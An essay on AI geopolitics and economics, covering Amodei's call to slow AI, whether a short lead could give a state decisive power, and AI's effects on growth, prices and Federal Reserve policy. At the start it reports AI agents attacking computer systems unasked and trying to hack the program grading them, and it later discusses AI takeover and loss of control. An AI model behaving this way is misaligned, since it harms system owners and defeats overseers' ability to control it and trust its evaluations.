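Amodei's September essay mainly argues for slowing AI down. His reasons were the faster pace of progress and an incident earlier in 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democracies then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

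Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, he wrote, those projects could "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)" (passage quoted in full in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible.

He hopes that slowing down would give safety researchers an extra year or two, but he estimates that the American lead over China is six to 12 months at most in nearly all cases. To get that much extra time, American companies would need a larger lead, or China would have to slow down as well.

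China's first response was hostile. A foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". President Trump also attacked it, saying that calls for a slowdown were part of a conspiracy that could let China overtake the United States.

Other critics doubted Amodei's motives or his facts. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race while preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. An interest in holding back competitors does not make an argument wrong, but it is a good reason to want evidence from people who have no such interest. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) objected that Amodei had no evidence that Chinese developers care less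 about safety, and that the United States is the country now using AI for military dominance. In *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argued that people who expect China to win if America slows down misread China's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

In the November essay, Amodei kept to his position, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and so encourages others to race.

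### How a lead in AI models would become domination

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei goes from a Chinese lead in AI to Chinese military domination without explaining the steps between them. One country might have the best model while another has more robots, better cyber defences or more factories that use AI. Bauschard is concerned with specific gaps, such as China being able to attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor repair. A better model also does not produce drones by itself, because somebody still has to obtain the minerals, make the parts, build the factories and train the units that will fly them.

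Timing makes this objection stronger. Suppose a new weapon takes three years to design, manufacture and deploy, and the rival's AI is a year behind. The rival can start on its own version, or on a defence, two years before the leader's weapon is ready. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* similarly argues that existing forces take years to absorb AI, so they gain almost nothing from a lead of a few months.

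Aschenbrenner would answer that robots could shorten those three years. But he also says that China is better than the United States at building things and added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. If victory depended on manufacturing, China might make up for weaker AI with more factories.

In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the think tank CNAS does not expect AGI to bring geopolitical dominance automatically, because a state would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives. It thinks that turning AGI into dominance might sometimes fail entirely. A state could still dominate its rivals if its lead lasted several years, or if it could win with something that needs no factories. While leads are as short as they are now, the case for a decisive advantage therefore depends heavily on cyberattacks.

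### Whether the leader would control its AI

The chain also depends on the leading state's AI doing what the state wants. People who expect AI to cause extinction doubt that it would. An AI that could disarm a great power might be able to overpower its owners too, and a state that hurries to stay ahead has less time to find out whether it would. Bauschard thinks Amodei contradicts himself in his essay by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that China's AI would remain an obedient weapon. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has warned that AI could take over within six to 12 months, and wants a pause until developers are much better at alignment, meaning making AI pursue the goals they intend. Aschenbrenner takes the risk seriously but argues that a long lead is the best protection against it. A state two years ahead, unlike one two months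 ahead, could spend six months on safety and still be first. That helps only if six months is enough and somebody can tell when the AI is safe. If continued control is added as a fifth claim, also 70% likely, the chance of a decisive advantage falls from about 24% to 17%. The 7-point difference is the chance that the leader would build AI that could defeat every rival and then lose control of it.

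### What this view implies for growth and prices

A government that accepted this argument would want as much computing power as possible for AI research and its armed forces. Hendrycks and colleagues regard AI chips as a basis of economic power, because a country with enough of them could add to its skilled workforce by running more AI. But chips being used for military research are not available for civilian work such as reading medical scans.

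Whether households became poorer would depend on how fast the economy grew. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, of which 5 go to computing and arms and 95 to everything else. The government then raises the share for computing and arms from 5% to 30%. Three years later, the result at different rates of growth would be:

| Growth per year | Total output | Computing and arms | Everything else |
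|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 116 | 35 | 81 |
| 11% | 137 | 41 | 96 |
| 30% | 220 | 66 | 154 |

At 5% growth, everything else shrinks by about 15%. At 11% it stays roughly the same, and at 30%, which Aschenbrenner considers plausible after robots take over physical work, it grows by more than 60%. At that rate, the leading state could arm itself heavily and still make its citizens much richer. The diversion would probably hurt most in the early years, before the robots arrived. Growth figures would not show all of this harm, since a billion spent on drones adds as much to GDP as a billion spent on medical care.

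Services would get cheaper more slowly, and in fewer places. In the earlier example, AI cut the cost of a service from 100 to 68.5. If the government's demand for chips raised the price of AI to half that of human labour, the service would cost 82.5. Customers in a country without access to AI would still pay 100.

A leader could keep others in that position only if nobody else sold comparable AI. Chinese models are often much cheaper than American ones. NDTV reports that the Chinese company Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for Egypt's government, and that American officials hurried to make a counteroffer in response. If the United States refused to sell, many countries would probably buy from China, as state B bought from a third state in the earlier example, and the world would have two blocs with cheap services.

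For this reason, the restrictions Amodei proposes focus on what China needs to build its own AI. He wants democracies to stop selling it advanced chips, prevent smuggling and crack down on unauthorised distillation. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* credits American controls on chip exports with helping to preserve a substantial lead in computing power, but says that Chinese laboratories' models are not far behind in intelligence.

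Restrictions can also harm the country that imposes them. China could respond by limiting exports of rare earths, which American companies need for precision-guided missiles and drones. American data centres also use many Chinese components. The Trump administration has been open to selling China some fairly advanced chips and has avoided harsher measures against smuggling.

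## The case that the outcome depends on whether others can adopt AI

Export controls and rules against distillation help a leading state only if its rivals would otherwise catch up. A third group of writers, mostly political scientists who study how technologies spread, accepts that AI may become very powerful but expects its effect on the balance of power to depend on how quickly other states can get it, pay for it and learn to use it.

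On this view, a lead in AI is decisive only if it is large enough to defeat a rival, lasts long enough for the leader to use it, and rests on something the rival cannot copy or offset in that time.

Suppose a leader needs three years to reorganise its armed forces around a new AI system. A rival copies the system after six months, spends a year building the data centres to run it, and then also needs three years to reorganise. The leader is ready after three years and the rival after four and a half, so the leader has a year and a half to use its advantage. If export controls stretched the rival's building work from one year to three, the leader would have three and a half years. Without those controls, a rival that could reorganise in one year would be ready six months before the leader.

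A rival may also find a defence that makes the new weapon less useful. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz gives the example of machine guns, which helped attackers when only one side had them. Once both sides had them, machine guns and barbed wire helped create the trench stalemate of the First World War.

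### Getting the technology, affording it and reorganising to use it

According to Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. The cost depends on the price of the hardware and on whether the technology comes from commercial products. A military has to change a lot if the innovation disrupts what it sees as its main task, or threatens the status of an elite such as an air force's fighter pilots.

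The theory implies that an expensive innovation requiring little reorganisation should help rich, established powers. A cheap one requiring a lot of reorganisation should favour newer or more flexible forces, because a military that already leads has the least reason to change.

A state has to get hold of the technology before cost or organisation matters. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who has built AI systems for the US government, list several ways to do so in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A rival could use spies, obtain a model's leaked parameters, distil the model, or find ways to train its own on older chips. It would have more trouble reproducing the chips, data, skilled people and institutional experience behind the model.

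Horowitz adds that commercial technologies usually spread faster than purely military ones. Railways let nineteenth-century armies move much faster, but merchants also wanted railways, so many countries soon built dense networks and none kept an advantage for long. Stealth aircraft have no civilian use and are expensive and complicated, so few states have copied them.

AI could follow either pattern. The software that recognises products in a shop is much like the software that recognises vehicles in drone footage. But a swarm of military drones has to adapt when an enemy shoots some of them down, and delivery companies don't face that problem. If the most important military uses of AI turn out to have no close commercial equivalent, commercial sales will do less to help rivals catch up.

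Some technologies, such as large aircraft carriers, cost so much that only rich and powerful countries operate them. Horowitz thought in 2018 that AI might spread more easily, since a finished model is software and needs far less computing power to run than to train. That is less reassuring now, because a state that wants AI to do the work of millions of people must run many copies at once, and Sullivan and Feldman think the hardware for running models may be as hard to reproduce as the hardware for training them. However, AI could help countries with plenty of money and few recruits; Horowitz mentions Australia, Israel and many European states.

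Even a state that has the technology and can pay for it may use it badly. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it had the best battleships in the world, and at first it wanted carriers mainly to launch planes that would spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships, and realised that a carrier could serve as a floating airfield and attack on its own. Even after this was known, the Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed, and by 2018 China was only beginning to do it well after 20 years of work.

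Horowitz saw early signs of the same problem with AI. The US military adopted Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone video, fairly easily because it did not threaten anyone's status. But the military did not fund the next stage of the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier without a pilot.

His article covers narrow AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task, not AGI, so some of what he says about the technology is out of date. His evidence about organisations is less dated, but that would change if AI became good enough to do much of the reorganising itself.

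### Ding's theory of how great powers rise

Jeffrey Ding applies a similar idea to whole economies in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that a country's rise depends more on how widely it uses a general-purpose technology than on whether it dominates the newest and fastest-growing industries, such as cotton textiles or chemicals. Many earlier writers thought that countries rose by dominating such industries. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, has uses in most industries and works well with other inventions. Steam power, electricity and computers are examples, and Ding expects AI to be another.

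To spread such a technology, a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to particular jobs, not just a few brilliant inventors. Ding calls the schools, courses and professional bodies that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure".

Ding's first case is Britain, which he argues led the First Industrial Revolution because machinery and the factory system spread through many of its industries. Britain had a large class of mechanical and civil engineers. Trade associations connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, and mechanics' institutes taught engineering in evening lectures. Ding does not claim that this explains all of Britain's rise. He said in a podcast by the think tank ECIPE (2025) that he was asking only how technology drove that rise, if it did.

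The late nineteenth century is a better test, because the country with the most celebrated inventions did not come out ahead. Germany had outstanding chemists and dominated the chemical industry. But according to Ding, the United States gained more overall by applying basic chemical processes in many industries and spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. Japan's challenge in the 1980s ended similarly. Japanese companies led the world in consumer electronics, but computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, which then had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

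Ding also tested the theory on a larger group of countries by comparing their training of software engineers with their use of computers. The larger group matters because it is easy to find a pattern that fits just a few great powers.

In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), a roundtable on the book, most reviewers found his history persuasive but doubted how much it could predict. Daniel Drezner objected that nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen wanted Ding to specify beforehand which institutions spread a technology well, because calling a country's institutions good after the technology has spread proves little. Ding conceded that he had not done this, and said the institutions had changed from one industrial revolution to the next, from evening lectures to computer science degrees.

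David Kang made the simpler objection that Japan was too small to overtake the United States. Ding replied that in the early 1990s Japan's output per person had reached about 85% of the American level, and its total output 71%. These figures cannot be on the same basis, because Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so 85% of American output per person would mean only about 43% of its total output. Kang's point therefore still has some force. The slow spread of computers may explain why Japan did not become more productive than the United States, but Japan would have needed about twice America's output per person to have a larger economy.

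Ding's cases are also about which country has the leading economy, and none of the winners came close to world domination. These shifts in leadership took decades. Drezner points out that, if Ding is right, such a shift begins long before it shows up in the statistics. Rivals would have plenty of time to respond to a state that gained an advantage this slowly.

### When rivals adopt too late

Wars can be much shorter than that, so even a brief delay in adoption can be disastrous. Horowitz notes that every country in mid-nineteenth-century Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them to move and concentrate its armies quickly. It defeated Austria in seven weeks in 1866 and France in about six months in 1870 and 1871, although the French infantry had the better rifle. Other armies then copied the Prussian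 methods.

Austria and France could get and afford the technology, but they still lost. Prussian generalship and French mistakes also contributed a lot to the result. But the wars suggest that a state can lose because it reorganised a few years too late, even when its equipment is as good as the enemy's.

They also show that such a lead may fall far short of a decisive strategic advantage. Prussia gained territory and united Germany under its leadership, but it did not dominate Europe, and its advantage shrank once other armies adapted. To turn victories like these into domination, a leader would have to defeat all its serious rivals before any of them could adapt. Ding and Allan Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021) extends the theory of general-purpose technologies from economic to military power, with electricity as its main comparison for AI.

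### How AGI might change the balance of power

Jacob Stokes, who wrote *Superpowers and AGI* for CNAS and doubts that AGI would bring dominance automatically, describes five ways in which it could change the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the information that people around the world receive
- new military capabilities
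- large-scale misalignment or loss of control over AI
- political effects that follow from the other changes

Who needs to adopt AGI depends on the kind of advantage a state wants. Its economy grows faster only if its own firms put AGI to use, and its armed forces gain only if they change how they fight. To influence what foreigners read and believe, however, a state would want other countries to adopt its AI, so keeping the technology to itself would be counterproductive. Losing control of AGI could leave the first state to build it worse off than if it had waited, and so could political unrest over lost jobs.

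Stokes calls this "informed speculation", and nobody has yet been able to test it. He also says AGI might emerge gradually and unnoticed, leaving neither government certain who was ahead. This would complicate any plan to use a short lead, because the leading government could lose much of its advantage before it knew it was ahead.

He expects the follower to try to copy the leader. He recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. China could make the same preparations.

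Sullivan and Feldman do not try to predict what will happen. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether other states will find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to build the best models or waiting to imitate them. With two answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds. The first two questions matter most for whether a lead could be decisive:

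| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches superintelligence | The first state to get there may keep a lasting economic and military advantage | Superintelligence spreads quickly, and states need strong defences against everyone who has it |
| AI levels off, with uneven abilities | The United States and China compete through steady research and industrial investment | States compete mainly to use AI widely and to sell it abroad |

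A lasting decisive advantage is likely only in the top left-hand box. In that box, whether China is racing affects who might gain the advantage. If China were not racing, the United States might have no rival for a while, though Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing as soon as it saw an American superintelligence.

The top right-hand box is also dangerous, because a state without superintelligence would be exposed until it copied its rival's, even if that took only months. Sullivan and Feldman therefore think the United States should probably stay at the frontier in that world while spending more on cyber defence, protection against biological attacks and other safeguards.

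Governments can also affect which of these scenarios occurs. For example, tighter export controls make catching up harder, and whether China races will depend partly on how hard it thinks catching up would be. The answers to the first two questions may also depend on each other, because a superintelligent AI might help its owner protect its secrets or help a rival steal them.

### Whether copying could keep up with AI

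All of this assumes that followers have enough time to copy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, disputed that assumption in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He accepted, for the sake of argument, that AI would develop without a sudden jump and across many competing projects, much like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

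Kokotajlo began with how fast weapons went out of date in the industrial era. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860, once navies had steamships with iron hulls. He thought that several times in the past 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. If progress were ten times faster, a lead of about three years might be enough, and if it were 100 times faster, about four months might be.

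Kokotajlo argued that a leading project can stay ahead while producing only a small part of the world's new ideas, because it can use everything that others publish as well as the discoveries it keeps secret. He was replying to the common objection that no project could invent more than the rest of the world combined.

Kokotajlo did not expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as AI research, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology in the country, as entrepreneurs and spies smuggled out designs and expertise. But Kokotajlo thought a whole economy was much harder to seal than one AI project.

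If copying always takes the same time, faster growth leaves the follower further behind. The table shows the follower's level as a share of the leader's, assuming that the follower copies everything the leader does, with a fixed delay.

| Leader's growth per year | Copied after six months | Copied after one year | Copied after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99% | 97% | 92% |
| 30% | 88% | 77% | 46% |
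| 100% (doubling) | 71% | 50% | 13% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 32% | 10% | 0.1% |

If a leader grows by 3% a year, about as fast as a healthy modern economy, a follower with a one-year delay is only 3% behind. If the leader doubles every year, the same delay leaves the follower at half the leader's level. So although copying has kept countries roughly level for a century, it might not be enough to keep them level during very fast growth.

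Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that "my original argument was wrong." He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

For example, suppose that everyone finds 100 ideas a year and the leader is 300 ideas ahead, a three-year lead. If shared discoveries then let everyone find 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas are a lead of less than four months. A leader that once needed a 30-year lead to dominate the world would now need only three years, but because its own lead would have shrunk by the same proportion, it would still have only a tenth of the lead it needed.

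If projects kept all their ideas secret, the leader's lead in time would not shrink. Kokotajlo compared such projects to two identical cars that speed up one after the other as they join a motorway. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays the same number of seconds behind. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas came from public research, its lead in time would shrink dramatically.

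He still thinks a shorter lead is enough when progress is faster, and that one company doing about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. In a comment on the review, he added that such an advantage was probably more likely this time than in the past because spying would not speed up as much as AI, but he was not sure this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

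The table assumes that copying takes the same time no matter how fast the leader grows. If copying sped up as much as growth, a follower that used to be a year behind would be about 16 days behind a leader that doubled every year, which would again put it 3% below the leader's level.

Some kinds of copying might speed up that much. A spy can steal a model's parameters within a few hours of getting into the right computer, and AI could make distillation faster. Building data centres and reorganising a ministry would take longer, but the leader has to do both too. If the leader's AI doubled in ability every year while its army took three years to absorb each improvement, its military strength would grow much more slowly than its AI, and a follower would have more time than the table suggests.

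Kokotajlo's argument is therefore most convincing if AI can remove these delays by designing factories, running robots and planning how to reorganise an army. The leader could then turn better AI into power almost at once. But a rival that obtained the same AI would get the same help, so staying ahead would depend mainly on keeping rivals from getting the leader's AI or the chips to run it.

### What this view implies for prices and for states

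If adoption decides the outcome, services would become cheaper first in the states that learned to use AI fastest. Suppose AI can raise a country's output from 100 to 150 once everyone uses it, and cut the cost of a typical service from 100 to 68.5, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that one state takes five years to adopt it fully and another takes 20, both at a steady pace.

After five years, the faster state produces 150 and pays 68.5 for the service, while the slower state produces 112.5 and pays about 92. The faster state's economy is a third larger, though the two started level and had access to the same AI. After 20 years they are level again, unless AI has kept improving and the slower state is always catching up with an older version. With a gap this size, the faster state could win a short war or attract investment for a decade, but the gap alone would not give it control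 over the other.

A leading state's best policy would depend on what enables its rivals to copy its AI. Sullivan and Feldman argue that if China could make good enough AI chips itself, American controls on chip exports would be almost useless. If China relied on theft or distillation instead, the controls could still delay it somewhat, because it would need chips to run the models it had copied.

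Easy copying would also discourage investment in the next generation of AI if competitors could reproduce leading models before the developers had earned back their costs. Buyers would enjoy low prices at first, but progress might slow, or governments might have to pay for more of the research. Easy copying would thus weaken the case for a decisive advantage, but also reduce the long-run gains people hope for from cheaper services.

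Secrecy would do little to help the leading state in such a world. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that the United States might do better to publish or widely license safe versions of important systems, so that other countries run them on American or allied equipment. They note that China already sells its technology abroad along with loans and large development projects. A country that runs its hospitals and tax offices on one supplier's AI would find it expensive to switch, so the supplier's government would have influence even over customers who could have bought a similar model elsewhere.

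## How far prices would fall and growth would rise

AI could cut a law firm's costs by a third and still do little for the whole economy, because legal work is only a small part of output. Economists usually estimate the economy-wide gain by multiplying the affected tasks' share of output by the average saving on those tasks. This rule is a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in the economics of productivity. The earlier household example used the same calculation. AI made 20% of the household's purchases 31.5% cheaper, so its total costs fell by 6.3%.

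### A cautious estimate from 2024

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu used this rule to estimate how much AI would raise American productivity over ten years. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* describes the main inputs:

- AI could affect about 20% of job tasks, according to a 2023 study by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere.
- Automating a task would be profitable within ten years in about 23% of cases, a figure from a study of computer vision. That leaves 4.6% of the economy.
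- AI would save about 27% of the cost of labour. Since labour is a little over half the total cost of these tasks, the saving on the total is about 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a 0.66% gain in total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment.

Acemoglu's 0.66% is the total for the decade, or less than 0.07% a year, although some reports treat it as a yearly figure. An earlier draft put the total at 0.71%, and *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, warned readers that this was not a yearly figure either. The blogger would have found 0.71 percentage points a year plausible, which is ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Acemoglu thought even his own estimate might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

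AI progress has made most of these inputs outdated. The 20% is based on what people expected of early-2023 language models, which could not work on a software project for a day without help. The 23% reflects the cost of one kind of AI in 2024, and the price of a given level of AI performance has since been falling about 13-fold a year. The 27% comes from early experiments in which people worked with an AI assistant, so it is weak evidence about AI that does a whole task alone. Acemoglu's caution about hard tasks is less outdated, since AI is still much weaker at work whose results are hard to check.

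The table shows what the same rule gives with higher inputs. The 31.5% saving is the one from the earlier service example.

| Assumptions | Share of output affected | Saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| Automation pays for every exposed task | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.28% |
| The same, with a larger saving | 20% | 31.5% | 6.3% | 0.61% |
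| Twice as many exposed tasks | 40% | 31.5% | 12.6% | 1.2% |

American total factor productivity has recently grown by about 0.9% a year, a rate that would slightly more than double in the last row. That would be a historic change, but less than the three- to fivefold acceleration that Brynjolfsson and colleagues require for AI to count as transformative.

The rule also leaves out faster research, which may be the largest effect. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that Acemoglu dismisses it in a single sentence. The post argues that productivity growth could double if more fields of science made advances by using large amounts of computing. The omission matters because the growth from automating a task such as contract drafting ends once every firm has done it, whereas faster research could keep adding to growth every year.

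### Bottlenecks

Hulten's theorem works well for small savings. When a saving is large, its effect depends heavily on whether firms can use more of the cheap task in place of the expensive ones.

Suppose a product needs an hour of design and an hour of testing, and neither can replace the other. A company with 100 workers puts 50 on each task and makes 50 products an hour. If AI then does all the design for free, all 100 workers can test, and output doubles to 100 products an hour. Further improvements in design AI can't raise it above that. Most of the gain would come even if AI only cut design time to six minutes per product, because the company could then make about 91 products an hour.

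The limit on output depends on how much work is left for people. If AI did 90% of the work at no cost, output could rise tenfold, and if it did 99%, a hundredfold. Automating the last few tasks would therefore raise output far more than making the automated ones cheaper.

Real firms have more freedom than the company in the example to change how they work. A software company might use cheap AI design to make products that need less testing. If firms and customers could always switch towards whatever became cheaper, so that each task kept half of total spending, a tenfold improvement in design would raise output about 3.2 times, and later improvements would keep raising it. Most industries are probably somewhere between these two cases.

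Some evidence of bottlenecks comes from programming, where AI has made the most progress. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. If tasks had to stay in fixed proportions, a company would get this increase in releases if writing code had been a little over a third of the cost of a release and nothing else had become cheaper. Some of the extra code may also have been of little use. People still had to decide what to build, check that it worked and find users for it.

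### Why some models predict explosive growth

If AI could do every task, including physical ones, no human bottleneck would remain, and growth would work differently.

In an ordinary economy, each added machine raises output by less than the one before, because there are only so many workers to operate them. Economists often assume that doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only about 27%. If AI could replace workers completely, a country could double its machines and its AI workers together, and output would double too. It could then reinvest part of the extra output in more of both, so population would no longer limit growth.

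Automating research could make growth faster still. Today, a richer country doesn't automatically have more researchers, and each new discovery tends to take more research than the one before. With AI researchers, higher output would pay for more chips, which would run more AI researchers, whose discoveries would raise output again. If this loop were strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research, the growth rate itself would keep rising. For example, if an economy doubled in 20 years, then in ten, then in five, and each later doubling also took half as long as the last, an infinite number of doublings would fit into 40 years.

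No real economy could grow without limit, so a model that predicts infinite output must omit something, such as energy, minerals or the time needed for experiments. But growth could still become extraordinarily fast before reaching those limits. Economists disagree about how likely this is. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a review of this research, reports that Aghion, Jones and Jones thought AI could sharply increase innovation but that a continuing need for people at some stages might cap growth. William Nordhaus looked for signs of such an acceleration in 2021 and concluded that it was not imminent.

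### RAND's comparison of tools and agents

Sytsma's own study, for RAND, compares two extreme versions of the years from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI helps people but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI agents can do any job, and firms can create more agents by buying computing hardware. The calculation is for the United States, though Sytsma thinks it applies to other advanced economies. Most of the inputs about AI are guesses, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges:

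- In Tool World, AI raises the number of ideas a researcher produces by 10 to 90%.
- In Agent World, one agent does the work of one to ten ordinary workers, or one to 20 researchers.
- Society invests between 0.3% and 10% of its output in computing hardware each year.
- Hardware gets 15% cheaper every year, until it costs 1% of its 2025 price.
- Agents can begin to multiply faster than the hardware itself at some point between 2026 and 2030.

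| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Averaged across the simulations, Agent World's economy is 3.55 times as large as Tool World's by 2045. A few extreme simulations, some with output thousands of times higher, pull this average up. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be about 1.65 times as large. In about 2% of the simulations, Agent World grows slightly more slowly than Tool World because its agents are inefficient and short of hardware.

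The two inputs that mattered most were how many agents a given amount of hardware could run and how much society invested in hardware. Growth also depended on how far AI took over research. The benefit was small when AI agents made up 10 to 50% of researchers, but when they made up more than 90%, growth accelerated dramatically after 2040.

The low growth in Tool World comes partly from how Sytsma built the model. In it, AI tools raise output only by helping researchers find new ideas, so a lawyer who uses AI to draft contracts twice as fast adds nothing. The service example alone would add about 0.6% a year, three times as much as all the AI in Tool World. Sytsma's figure is therefore a poor guide to the growth that cheaper services could bring.

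Agent World has the opposite bias, since it has no bottlenecks from tasks only people can do. Sytsma also assumes that AI is safe, does what people want and faces no political resistance. The model does not limit the number of agents by the electricity available, although one forecast that Sytsma cites has data centres needing up to 327 gigawatts by 2030, nearly four times the 2022 level. For these reasons, Sytsma treats Agent World as an upper bound. But it may be too cautious about how quickly AI gets cheaper. It assumes that hardware prices fall by only 15% a year and adds limited gains from software, whereas the price of AI has been falling much faster.

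Sytsma also calculated that if a country stayed with tools, the added safety or stability would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's output to make up for the lost growth. Reaching Agent World a year earlier would be worth about 60% of a year's output, which would give governments and companies a strong reason to hurry even if no rival threatened them.

### Why cheap services need not mean deflation

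Even with much faster growth, a central bank could prevent deflation by keeping total spending growing faster than output. If output grew by 5.8% a year, as in Agent World, a central bank aiming for 2% inflation would need spending to grow by about 7.9%. If output grew by 30%, spending would have to grow by almost 33%. Central banks have no experience of managing an economy that grows that fast, so they might miss their target by a lot in either direction.

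In the short run, building data centres pushes prices up by raising demand for chips, electricity, copper and construction workers. American companies' spending on equipment grew at an annual rate of 21.8% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). Data centres are also one reason for higher electricity costs. *From the Farm to the Fed*, an article in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that these costs would add 0.2 percentage points to American inflation in 2026 and 0.15 points in 2027.

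Expectations can have the same effect. If people believe AI will make them richer, they may spend more now, and companies may invest more, before the economy can produce more. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026) used the St. Louis Fed's model of the economy and found that hopes of future productivity gains could raise inflation in this way.

Households will also spend some of what they save on services on things that are hard to produce more of, such as housing in a city with no room to build. Suppose a household there spends 25 of every 100 on housing. AI saves it 6.3 on services, and it uses 2 of that to bid for a better home. If every household does the same, rents rise by 8% and nobody gets a better home. Almost a third of what households saved on services such as legal advice and software goes to landlords.

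### The dispute at the Federal Reserve

Federal Reserve officials have argued about these effects throughout 2026. Before Warsh became chairman in May, he argued that AI would hold inflation down and so allow lower interest rates. If AI lets the economy produce more at lower cost, cheaper borrowing can raise spending without raising inflation. Newsmax's *Warsh Bets on AI Boom to Justify Fed Rate Cuts* (2026), which summarises coverage by *The New York Times*, reported in February that Warsh admitted the evidence would arrive late, so officials might have to "make a bet".

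Some economists saw a precedent for early rate cuts in the 1990s, when computers were spreading and Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve chairman, credited faster productivity growth with helping to contain inflation. Others replied that tariffs and tighter immigration made 2026 too different to justify such cuts.

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said the AI boom was unlikely to be a reason for lowering interest rates, and he expected companies' demand for capital to push them up. Philip Jefferson, the vice chair, said lasting productivity gains would probably raise the neutral rate, at least for a time. The neutral rate is the interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows the economy. It would rise because companies with more profitable projects want to borrow more, and people who expect higher incomes want to save less.

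This objection applies even if Warsh is right about productivity. Suppose AI raises the neutral rate from 3% to 4%. A central bank that keeps its rate at 3%, expecting AI to hold prices down, would then encourage extra spending. Warsh's case for lower rates therefore holds only if AI soon expands what the economy can produce by more than it expands what people want to buy.

Axios' *Warsh: AI spending may lift prices without fueling lasting inflation* explains why Warsh did not think the price rises he predicted in July had to be inflationary. He expected a "supply response", in which producers would make more to meet the higher demand. The price of chips might then jump once instead of rising year after year. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, was more concerned, and said rising costs for electricity and some goods were beginning to affect prices.

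By November, Warsh's colleagues were more worried. Governor Christopher Waller said a half-point rate rise might be necessary in December. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, pointed to services inflation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CPI Rose 0.4% Month Over Month as Goolsbee Flagged Services Inflation* (2026). Cheap AI should eventually hold down the price of services, so inflation there fits poorly with Warsh's forecast.

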